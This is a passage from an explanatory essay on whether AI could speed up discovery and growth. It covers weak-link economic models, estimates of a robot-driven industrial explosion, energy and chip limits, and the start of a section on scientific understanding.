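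Amodei said Anthropic suspected it had found a new way to edit genes. But it doesn't yet know what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's news release.

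The result shows that AI can speed up a search through existing data, which few people doubted. How much this helps discovery as a whole depends on the search's share of the work. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* quotes a widely shared post in which a biologist argues that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. If the search would have taken two months of a four-year project, doing it instantly would shorten the project by only about 4%.

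Who found the system first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. He also says his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). His claim doesn't establish that the agents used his work. If they did, the 21 hours would be weak evidence of how quickly AI can find such a pattern unaided. Otherwise, the agents took less than a day to find something a specialist had also found, much as Co-Scientist did with Penadés's explanation.

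Either way, the 21 hours cover only the part of the work AI can do on a computer. The time Anthropic's laboratory takes to find out what the enzyme system does would be a better measure of how far thinking can shorten experiments.

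## Would the slowest parts of the economy hold back the rest?

In an economy, as in a laboratory, a step that nobody can speed up delays everything that depends on it. Economists' standard example of a weak link is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, too brittle to hold. Once the seals failed, the quality of the other parts could not save the shuttle. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of economic development around this idea in 1993, and Charles Jones of Stanford has since applied it to AI.

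Jones points out that people with a desktop computer today have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but aren't 100 million times as productive. They still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. AI that could do nearly all the thinking would make those decisions too, but people would still do much of the building, repairing and caring for others.

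Weak links would slow deployment most directly. They would also slow discovery, because research needs buildings, equipment and electricity from the rest of the economy.

### Why infinite output of some tasks isn't enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the argument to AI. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise it, the paper found that AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and cause a growth singularity, but that hard-to-improve sectors keep growth bounded. The 2017 model still allows a growth explosion if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

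The production function extends the formula for a laboratory that needs thinking and experiments to any number of tasks:

*Y* = (sum of α_i·*Y*_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*Y* is total output, *Y*_i is the output of task *i*, α_i is the task's weight and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *Y*_i^ρ shrinks towards zero as *Y*_i grows. A task with infinite output therefore drops out of the sum, but the other terms don't change. With an elasticity of 0.5 and three equally weighted tasks, making two of them infinite triples total output, which then stays at that level until the third task improves.

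Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the function to calculate how much richer a country would be if some tasks suddenly cost nothing. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% richer if the elasticity is 0.5. If it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be only 0.9%. The table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy and gives GDP as a multiple of today's.

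| Elasticity | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | Half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 |

Jones's essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* includes a similar calculation, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The journal's managing editor reports it in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives this figure with an elasticity of 0.2, while an elasticity of 0.5 would double GDP.

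These calculations are too pessimistic in one respect, because they treat the replaced workers as idle. Suppose AI takes over half of all labour, the elasticity is 0.3, and the people it replaces move into the remaining jobs and do them equally well. The labour available for those jobs then doubles. If that labour and capital have equal weight in production, output rises by about 48% instead of 19%. The calculations also give a single jump in output and leave out any effect of unlimited AI thinking on research. Jones and Tonetti include that effect in a fuller model based on the history of automation.

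### What automation has contributed so far

In the fuller model, either people or machines do each task, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as machines go on improving faster than people do. This gives

TFP growth = baseline improvement + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people,

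where the lead is the difference between the yearly rates at which machines and people get better at their tasks. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline improvement of −0.1% a year, a capital share of 0.35 and a lead of at least 3.6 percentage points. Together these account for the 1.2% a year by which TFP actually grew.

They then ask what would have happened if no further task had passed from people to machines after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that they hardly affected total output. People would have kept doing everything else at much the same speed. They estimate that halting automation in this way would have removed at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023. Growth came mainly from using machines for more tasks, so an AI that only gets better at what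 computers already do would add little.

The result depends partly on the elasticity of 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits, because the studies partly measure firms automating new tasks. They also note that computers' share of business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and is about 3.0% now, despite the enormous increase in computing power. An elasticity above 1 would have made that share rise. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, but those computers couldn't take over most kinds of thinking.

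### ChatGPT as a historian of automation

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises sources, which tasks machines had taken over and when. They considered hiring research assistants, but decided that the work would take too long and that different people would judge differently. For each industry, ChatGPT first listed 100 or more essential tasks, such as assembling engines or fitting windscreens in car factories. It then estimated how automated each task was at intervals of about a decade. Based on the average of these estimates across tasks, 33% of private business was automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

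The lead of machines over people is very sensitive to ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, 1.7%. Jones and Tonetti start from labour productivity growth of 2.3% a year, adjusted for labour's share of income. They subtract the part that came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks, which is the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), or 2.4%. This leaves a baseline improvement of −0.1%. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, they should subtract only 1.2%, which raises the baseline to 1.1%, nearly all of TFP growth. In their robustness check, the machines' lead then falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They give no figure for the frozen-automation experiment in that case, but a lead of 0.1 points could account for only a few per cent of TFP growth.

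The figures also changed between drafts. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates "the key 'weak link' in our results so far". That draft put the machines' lead at five points or more and concluded that freezing automation would have removed essentially all productivity growth. The 87% comes from the March draft, which is also preliminary. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to see how consistent its answers are, but consistent answers could still all be too high. A better test would be to have historians of a few industries date the automation of the same tasks without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

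Changing the elasticity weakens the result less. With an elasticity of 0.1, freezing automation would still have removed at least 57% of TFP growth. So weak links probably mattered a lot in the past if ChatGPT's dates are roughly right. But we can't conclude much from the estimates if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two.

### Two versions of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function to their model. New ideas improve machines, better machines automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They run the model at two speeds.

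If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. For the next 75 years, growth is almost the same whether people eventually stop doing every task or keep 3% of them forever, because many other weak links remain.

In the faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their productivity has grown 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's. Economic growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May show even higher growth in this case, reaching 13%, which the blogger Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. Fitting a century of economic growth into a decade requires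 about 22% a year, a rate the economy would pass between 2040 and 2060. These dates are probably too early for this scenario, though, because the simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

The two futures look very different, but the slower one is close to the threshold for an eventual explosion. Jones and Tonetti measure how strongly growth feeds on itself with

Φ = (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth,

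and growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. With people improving by 0.5% a year, an automation rate of 1.7% and output growth of 3%, Φ is about 0.98. An automation rate just above 1.75% would take it past 1. ChatGPT's estimates can't be accurate enough to show which side of the threshold the economy is on. The model gives a more robust answer about timing, because near the threshold any acceleration takes many decades.

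### Is the slow pace an assumption or a finding?

Critics object that both versions base the pace of automation on the past, although the dispute is about whether AI will change that pace. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about the January draft, argues that a growth economist would have recognised the model's building blocks ten years ago. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about systems that learn many tasks. Bayesian Investor makes the same point and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

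Jones replies that electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet each transformed the economy, and several also automated parts of research, yet American growth stayed near 2% a year. He suggests that growth might have slowed without such inventions, in which case AI may only keep it going. He also notes that self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military research agency, in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later.

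This record is a good reason to doubt that any single invention will speed up growth, but each of those inventions took over a limited range of tasks. AI that could do nearly all the thinking in research would, by definition, take over a much wider range. The history of electricity has little bearing on whether such AI will arrive soon.

Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once no weak link needs human labour. Jones and Tonetti's equations give the same result. If machines can do every task, output depends only on capital that keeps improving, and growth explodes. But if 5% of tasks always need people, infinite output of the other 95% raises total output only 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long some tasks will still need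 people. Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of the difference to the date when robots will match human labour, which he expects to be around 2030.

Not every human task would hold back technology, however. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include looking after a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring an old building. If all of these stayed slow and expensive, only the rewiring would do much to delay a new laboratory. A weak link in consumption can slow GDP growth without slowing research. Jones and Tonetti's model can't separate these two effects, because it assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI can't automate research first.

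That simplification also rules out a fast feedback loop within AI research. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* notes that the model puts ideas about AI in the same stock as all other ideas. Davidson and colleagues treat research fields separately, and in their model sufficiently fast automation can overcome bottlenecks.

The post suggests other changes that would make growth faster. One is to account for inventors' strong incentive to work on bottlenecks, which are expensive, whereas in the model each new idea improves machines at every task. But inventors had the same incentive throughout the period Jones and Tonetti measured, so the slow version already reflects its average effect. The post's suggestion that AI could help people with the tasks they keep is more promising. In the model, a better computer does nothing for a task that a person performs, so a doctor with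 an AI assistant examines patients no better than a doctor without one.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the optimists. When machines improve, the tasks they already do become cheaper and take a smaller share of spending. This is part of the Baumol effect, which William Baumol used to explain why services that improve slowly, such as live music, keep getting more expensive. In the paper's model, where machines learn from data, automation spreads to new tasks fast enough to outweigh this effect, and capital's share of income rises. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if that share reaches 100%, but it can also explode while the share stays well below 100% if automation is fast enough.

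Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. More news of AI progress may therefore do little to bring their forecasts closer together.

### Technology can advance faster than GDP

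Even if the economists are right about GDP, discovery could be much faster than their growth rates suggest. GDP growth weights each sector's progress by its share of spending. A sector with 3% of spending whose productivity grows 13% a year, about the rate in the American computer industry between 1987 and 2017, adds roughly 0.4 percentage points to growth. Doubling that pace would transform computing, but at first it would add only another 0.4 points. That contribution would shrink if the sector's share of spending fell, as computers' share has since 2000.

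The small weight is partly justified. Once people have plenty of computing, they value a little more of it less than better housing or care, and GDP growth reflects that. But what people will pay for one more unit of something is a poor guide to how far the science behind it has advanced. A cheap cure for a common disease might even lower measured output if it replaced years of expensive treatment.

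Conversable Economist draws a similar distinction from Jones's essay. If research with AI gave the average person several more decades of healthy life, that could matter more than its effect on output. So growth of 2.5% a year in 2075 would suggest that people were still spending most of their money on things that had improved slowly, but medicine or materials science could still have made a century of progress in a decade.

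TFP has the same defect, which affects the estimate that research effort alone could produce about 280 years of progress in a decade. Bloom and colleagues measured how quickly ideas get harder to find partly from economy-wide TFP. If weak links kept past discoveries from raising TFP, that measure already includes some of the weak-link effect. Subtracting the whole effect from the 280 years would count part of it twice.

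### Where today's gains go missing

The clearest current evidence of weak links comes from programming, because AI has changed it most. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. People still have to decide what a program should do, test it, and fit it into other systems. Some of the extra code may also be of little use.

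The two figures fit a weak-link model in which coding is half the work of a release and the elasticity is 0.3, since a 180% rise in coding would then raise releases by 30%. They fit equally well if the elasticity is 1 and coding is only a quarter of the work. Another large rise in coding, as AI wrote more code, would be better evidence about the elasticity than the current gap between the figures. With a hundred times as much coding, releases would be about 35% above their original level in the first case and more than three times that level in the second.

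In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, which he attributes to the work they do besides reading scans. In his view, automating three-quarters of the tasks in a job can raise wages because the remaining tasks become more valuable, but automating all of them, as self-driving cars may do to Uber drivers, pushes wages down.

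Gains from AI are hard to find across firms in general, judging by a survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This may be partly because many firms have barely begun to use it, and a delay in deployment isn't evidence about the elasticity. Forecasts that start from today's uses of AI differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. Even the higher figure is far from a tenfold acceleration, but both forecasts are for AI that helps with some tasks, not AI that could do nearly all the thinking.

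## What limits do industry, energy and the laws of physics set?

Many of the economy's slow tasks are physical, such as building laboratories and repairing machines. Robots could take over much of this work if AI learned to control them well. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so machines can already do skilled physical work if something competent controls them. Factories could then make robots that build more factories.

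### Machines that build machines

A country that doubled its factories today would run short of people to work in them, and raising a new worker takes about twenty years. If factories could build robots to do the work instead, then doubling the mines, power plants, factories and robots would double output. The rate of growth would depend on how long the whole system takes to produce a copy of itself.

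Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economists' models of this case. In the simplest one,

output = *A* × machines + *B* × people,

where *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if *A* never rises, the machines multiply exponentially. If better technology raises *A*, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would greatly speed up growth by itself, whereas automating research alone might not.

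Natural resources could still hold growth back, because machines can't make more land. If the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else is 1, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the resources' share of income. With a share of 5%, output would grow 20% a year if technology improved 1% a year. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the share is the same, output could rise only twentyfold, or a little over four doublings.

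Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a ceiling would matter soon, partly because the resources' share of income is below 5% and isn't clearly rising. That share is weak evidence about an economy with a thousand times as many machines, because it would rise only once resources became scarce. Their physical argument is better. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, and the rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread in low concentrations, so a civilisation with enough energy could mine them.

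### How long would a copy take?

*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three stages of industrial growth. At first AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the system copies itself about once a year. Finally, machines built to atomic precision might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

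Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar yearly figure from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from every other in 2017. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity. Binder replaces every worker with robots and chips, puts all output into expansion, and calculates the fastest rate at which the industries could grow together. He finds that output would double about once a year, without any new technology. Buying the robots hardly slows this growth, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

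Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) tests some of the assumptions. Poorer ores would slow growth very little, even if copper and nickel mines needed two or three times as much equipment. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that switched to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double.

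These are maximum rates for an economy that reinvests everything. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If the owners of an automated economy reinvested half, it would double every 20 months. A commenter on the post asks who would buy so many products if people remained in control. Binder expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting to avoid falling behind one another, but that is a prediction about their choices, which input-output tables can't test. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

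Some tasks might also continue to need people. Binder calculates that if these were 5% of tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He assumes that people replaced by machines move into the remaining jobs, so his figure is too high if those jobs need years of training. Jones and Tonetti's equations gave only a 3.6-fold rise for the same share of tasks, but they left the replaced workers idle.

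Growth would start slowly in any case, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

### Objections to explosive growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine objections to the idea that AI could make world output grow by more than 30% a year. These include regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for services from other people. Erdil and Besiroglu find none of the objections decisive, partly because critics rarely calculate how much growth their proposed limits would still allow. They take regulation seriously, but think regulators would usually need lasting global cooperation to prevent such growth. They put the odds of widespread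 automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

One of their calculations shows how much depends on the cost of an artificial worker. With no technological progress, output grows by more than 30% a year if that cost is below

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate the cost at $15,000, from the price of computing and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Saving a fifth of output would then be enough. If the worker cost $150,000, however, the economy would have to save everything, and above that price no saving rate would work. Plausible estimates of the brain's computation span four orders of magnitude, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, so this calculation can't show that growth would be explosive from the start. It could become so later, as computing gets cheaper.

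### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Electricity generation would be by far the slowest part of an all-electric economy to copy. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) calculates that electricity generation using today's solar farms would take about 1.6 years to produce enough output to replace itself, compared with about 19 days for the steel industry.

Binder therefore designed a solar power system that can be copied quickly. Most of an ordinary panel's mass keeps it working outdoors for decades, but his panels last only a year. They are plastic films less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which a machine rolls out over the ground and staples down. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, absorb the light. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night by turning iron ore into iron, and release it as the iron rusts. With 1,000 km of power lines, the system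 takes 10.4 days to produce as much energy as went into making it.

Making the factories takes energy too. The growth rate *g*, per day, then satisfies

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1.

The first term represents the energy in the panels, lines and batteries, and the second the energy in the factories that make them. The second term grows faster with *g* because when the economy grows quickly, most factories are new and have not yet produced much. Solving for *g* gives about 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. In four versions of the design, it stays between ten days and a month even if transport adds as much as twelve days to every step.

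Some parts of the design are unproven. The batteries' catalyst must last a year, but in tests it has lasted hundreds of hours. Binder also used an AI model, Claude, to estimate how light each factory could be, and some estimates are optimistic by today's standards. Aluminium smelters now take 2.4 times as long as his design assumes to make up for the energy that went into their equipment, and copper smelters take 3.4 times as long. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at about 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present energy use. However, seawater could supply more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

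Even so, the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much. If every energy requirement were ten times higher, both numbers in the equation would rise tenfold, and the system would still double every 81 days.

The more serious difficulty is that the rest of industry might not keep up. In Binder's model of today's industries, making energy free would only shorten the economy's doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips may be harder to copy quickly than power systems because they have longer supply chains.

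A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's article reasonably objects to treating biology as an upper limit on how fast machines could copy themselves, since evolution didn't search for the fastest possible copying. But living things may also copy themselves quickly because they do less than a machine might. The fastest microalgae double every couple of hours. As Binder notes, though, they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. A machine that did those things would need wires and batteries, which take energy to make at any scale.

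### The shortages of 2026

Industry is now growing far more slowly than these designs would allow. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centres' demand for power is growing 19% a year while the grid grows 2%. In Binder's forecast, the first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years, or about 19% growth a year. Even this slow first stage of his industrial explosion would require the power supply to grow more than nine times as fast as the grid does now.

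Equipment shortages are one reason for the gap. Buyers wait up to 128 weeks for large transformers and five to seven years for the heaviest gas turbines, according to BIC Magazine's *Navigating the $150B power boom and reality gap*. Some companies plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power beside their data centres. But in *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, the research organisation RAND found that these projects need many of the same scarce parts.

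Memory chips are scarce too. The contract price of a common type rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*. The manufacturer SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. One of its new plants will cost $13 billion and won't open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* reports that an advanced chip plant typically takes three to five years to go from the start of construction to mass production.

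In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth, because they make up a small share of all physical capital and industry could offset the long lead times by building more plants at once. The memory shortage is evidence against industry doing this quickly. Memory prices have risen more than fivefold, yet the research firm TrendForce, cited by Sözcü, expects supply to grow little before 2028.

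However, the shortage may partly reflect manufacturers' caution. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk that they will end up with too much capacity, which gives them a reason to build less than customers want today. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that data-centre builders also lack skilled workers and face local opposition. Robots could replace the missing workers, but wouldn't remove the opposition.

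A simple calculation shows that growth could be far faster than today's even if every factory and machine took as long to build as a chip plant, about four years. Suppose an economy would double every year if new equipment started working at once. With four-year construction, materials would wait about two years on average before the equipment started working, because builders commit them gradually. The yearly growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = 0.69*e*^(−2*g*), which halves the growth rate and gives a doubling time of two years.

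That would be fast enough to relieve a shortage of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs is 0.5, speeding up discovery tenfold would require about 6.5 times today's physical inputs. An economy that doubled every two years could supply them in under five and a half years after the slow start.

### How much energy can people use on Earth?

People use about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. Satellites measure sunlight above the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre, so the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts. It reflects roughly 30% and absorbs the rest, about 120,000 terawatts. Human power use would reach that level after 12.7 doublings.

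Using all of that energy would leave none for plants. If Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, farms and forests included, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is 8.4 doublings away.

Heat could become a problem sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nuclear plants, fossil fuels and solar power beamed down from space all add heat that the Earth wouldn't otherwise absorb. Energy use would reach 2,000 terawatts after fewer than seven doublings from today's level. Spread over the planet's surface, that comes to 3.9 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about the same amount, and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimates that this would warm the planet by about 3°C.

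If people added 120,000 terawatts of heat, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much as it does now. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the Earth's absolute temperature would rise by 19%, or roughly 50°C. Effects such as extra water vapour would warm it further.

Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But dark panels absorb light that pale ground would reflect. If panels covered all the land and absorbed an extra tenth of the sunlight falling on them, they would add about 6 watts of heat per square metre averaged over the planet, more than a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would add.

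| Level of energy use | Terawatts | Doublings from today | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if use doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added heat equals the effect of doubled carbon dioxide | 2,000 | 6.8 | 240 years | 14 years |
| Binder's panels cover all land | 6,000 | 8.4 | 290 years | 17 years |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 120,000 | 12.7 | 440 years | 25 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 44 | 1,550 years | 89 years |

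Industry in space could release its heat without warming the Earth. It could also collect sunlight that misses the planet, ultimately with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The Sun's output is about two billion times what the Earth intercepts, which allows for another 32 doublings. But Binder's doubling times don't apply there, because his tables describe industry on Earth, and nobody has comparable data for mines and factories in space.

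Exponential growth would end even for a civilisation that spread to other stars. It couldn't expand faster than light, so the volume it could reach would grow at most with the cube of time. After a hundred years of such expansion, its resources could grow by about 3% a year, and after a thousand years by only 0.3%.

### How far are today's chips from the limits?

A civilisation with a fixed energy supply could compute more if it used less energy for each operation. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* describes a current server that performs 3 × 10^16 low-precision operations a second and uses about 12 kilowatts. Each operation therefore takes about 4 × 10^−13 joules, enough in principle to erase about 140 million bits.

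If an operation on small numbers has to erase 100 to 1,000 bits, chips could become about a hundred thousand to a million times more efficient. Engineers might never get that close to the limit, because circuits near it have to run slowly to avoid errors. They might also go beyond it with reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, though nobody has built one that could compete with ordinary chips. Better algorithms could also do the same job in fewer operations.

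The human brain is a more modest benchmark. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the server uses 400 watts to do the same amount of computation, whereas the brain uses about 20. On that estimate, evolution has already produced something 20 times as efficient as the server.

This limit is close enough to stop AI researchers from fitting a century of progress in chips' energy efficiency into a decade. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues. If energy efficiency improved at that rate, chips with room for a millionfold improvement would reach the limit in 34 years, though AI researchers might get them there sooner. A century at the same rate would require an improvement of about 4 × 10^17, far more than conventional chips could ever achieve.

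The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a large computer can work together. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side. To an AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person, that delay would seem like more than a minute. A signal would take nearly 17 minutes to cross a Dyson sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, which would seem to the same AI like more than eleven days. A computer that large would have to divide its work into parts that rarely needed to communicate.

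### Estimating one technology at a time

We can't tell from a physical limit how soon anyone could reach it, so Epoch AI proposes estimating the time for particular technologies. A researcher would define a technology exactly and state assumptions about AI, such as the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they control. The researcher would then estimate how long those workers would need, or what resources they would use.

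Epoch AI's example is a probe that would land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg started from a probe design published in the 1980s, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and analysed the physics. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe, but they didn't estimate how much sooner a given number of AI workers could do it. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis that makes such assumptions about automated labour, Binder's solar design.

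Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets shows that this kind of reasoning can succeed. His equation is

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass/final mass).

A rocket needs about 9.4 km/s to reach orbit, including losses on the way up. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen produces an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so each tonne that arrives in orbit requires about 8.5 tonnes at launch. Gunpowder's exhaust speed is about 1 km/s, so each tonne would require 12,000 tonnes at launch. Tsiolkovsky could therefore reject gunpowder and choose liquid fuel without building either rocket.

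But he couldn't have calculated that a rocket would first reach space 41 years later. The timing depended on pumps, cooling and guidance systems that engineers had to develop through many tests, and on Germany's decision to pay for them during a war. AI workers might have designed those systems much faster, but we can't estimate from the equation alone how many tests they would have needed. Epoch AI also concedes that it picked successful examples, and that the record might look worse if we could see all the failed ones.

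The method is most useful when the researcher finds a workable route. If a billion AI workers as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. Failing to find a route is weaker evidence, because smarter workers might find one the researcher missed. Estimates also can't account for failures nobody has anticipated. Binder can calculate how much energy it takes to make his battery catalyst, but only a long test can show whether the catalyst survives a year outdoors.

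### Would discovery run out?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a possible end to technological progress that he calls technological maturity. A civilisation reaches it when it has nearly every worthwhile capability that physics permits. The civilisation might still discover new facts, but they would hardly increase what it could do.

A few industries are already close to physical limits on some measures. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, and that ratio has barely changed in decades, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. No number of AI researchers could cut the energy needed to make steel by more than about half. Binder expects his solar panels to turn 25% of sunlight into electricity, and the limit for a two-layer cell is about 46%.

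The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that science might be near its end because scientists had already made the greatest discoveries, such as evolution and quantum mechanics. He expected them mostly to fill in details or propose theories that nobody could test. He may eventually be right about fundamental physics, since people can discover a basic law only once, as Lagrange pointed out. But similar predictions have failed. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought that most of the grand underlying principles of physics had probably been established, and six years later Max Planck began quantum theory. When nobody can test new theories, science is short of experiments but may still have more to discover.

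Invention has much more room, because inventors can keep combining what they already know, as Weitzman argued. A protein 100 amino acids long, with 20 kinds possible at each position, has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible versions. Even if a computer could check each version using only the energy needed to erase a single bit at room temperature, the Sun's whole output over its remaining five billion years would let it check fewer than one in 10^65 of them.

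People could run out of proteins worth finding, even though they will never run out of proteins to try. Once a drug cures every patient with a disease and has no side effects, there is little left to improve. Medicine is a long way from that for most diseases, and nobody knows whether physics and biology allow it for all of them. Genewein and colleagues caution that even a superintelligent AI might be unable to cure ageing.

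## Can discovery advance without human understanding?

Some critics of AI-driven science think discovery depends on people understanding why their results hold. If they are right, the need for human understanding would limit discovery much earlier than energy or materials would.

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose typical consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculations. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, adopt this criterion because it concerns what scientists can do rather than how they feel. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics. It would transform technology, but physicists who had only its predictions would have to consult it again about each new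 case.

### Three ways to lack understanding

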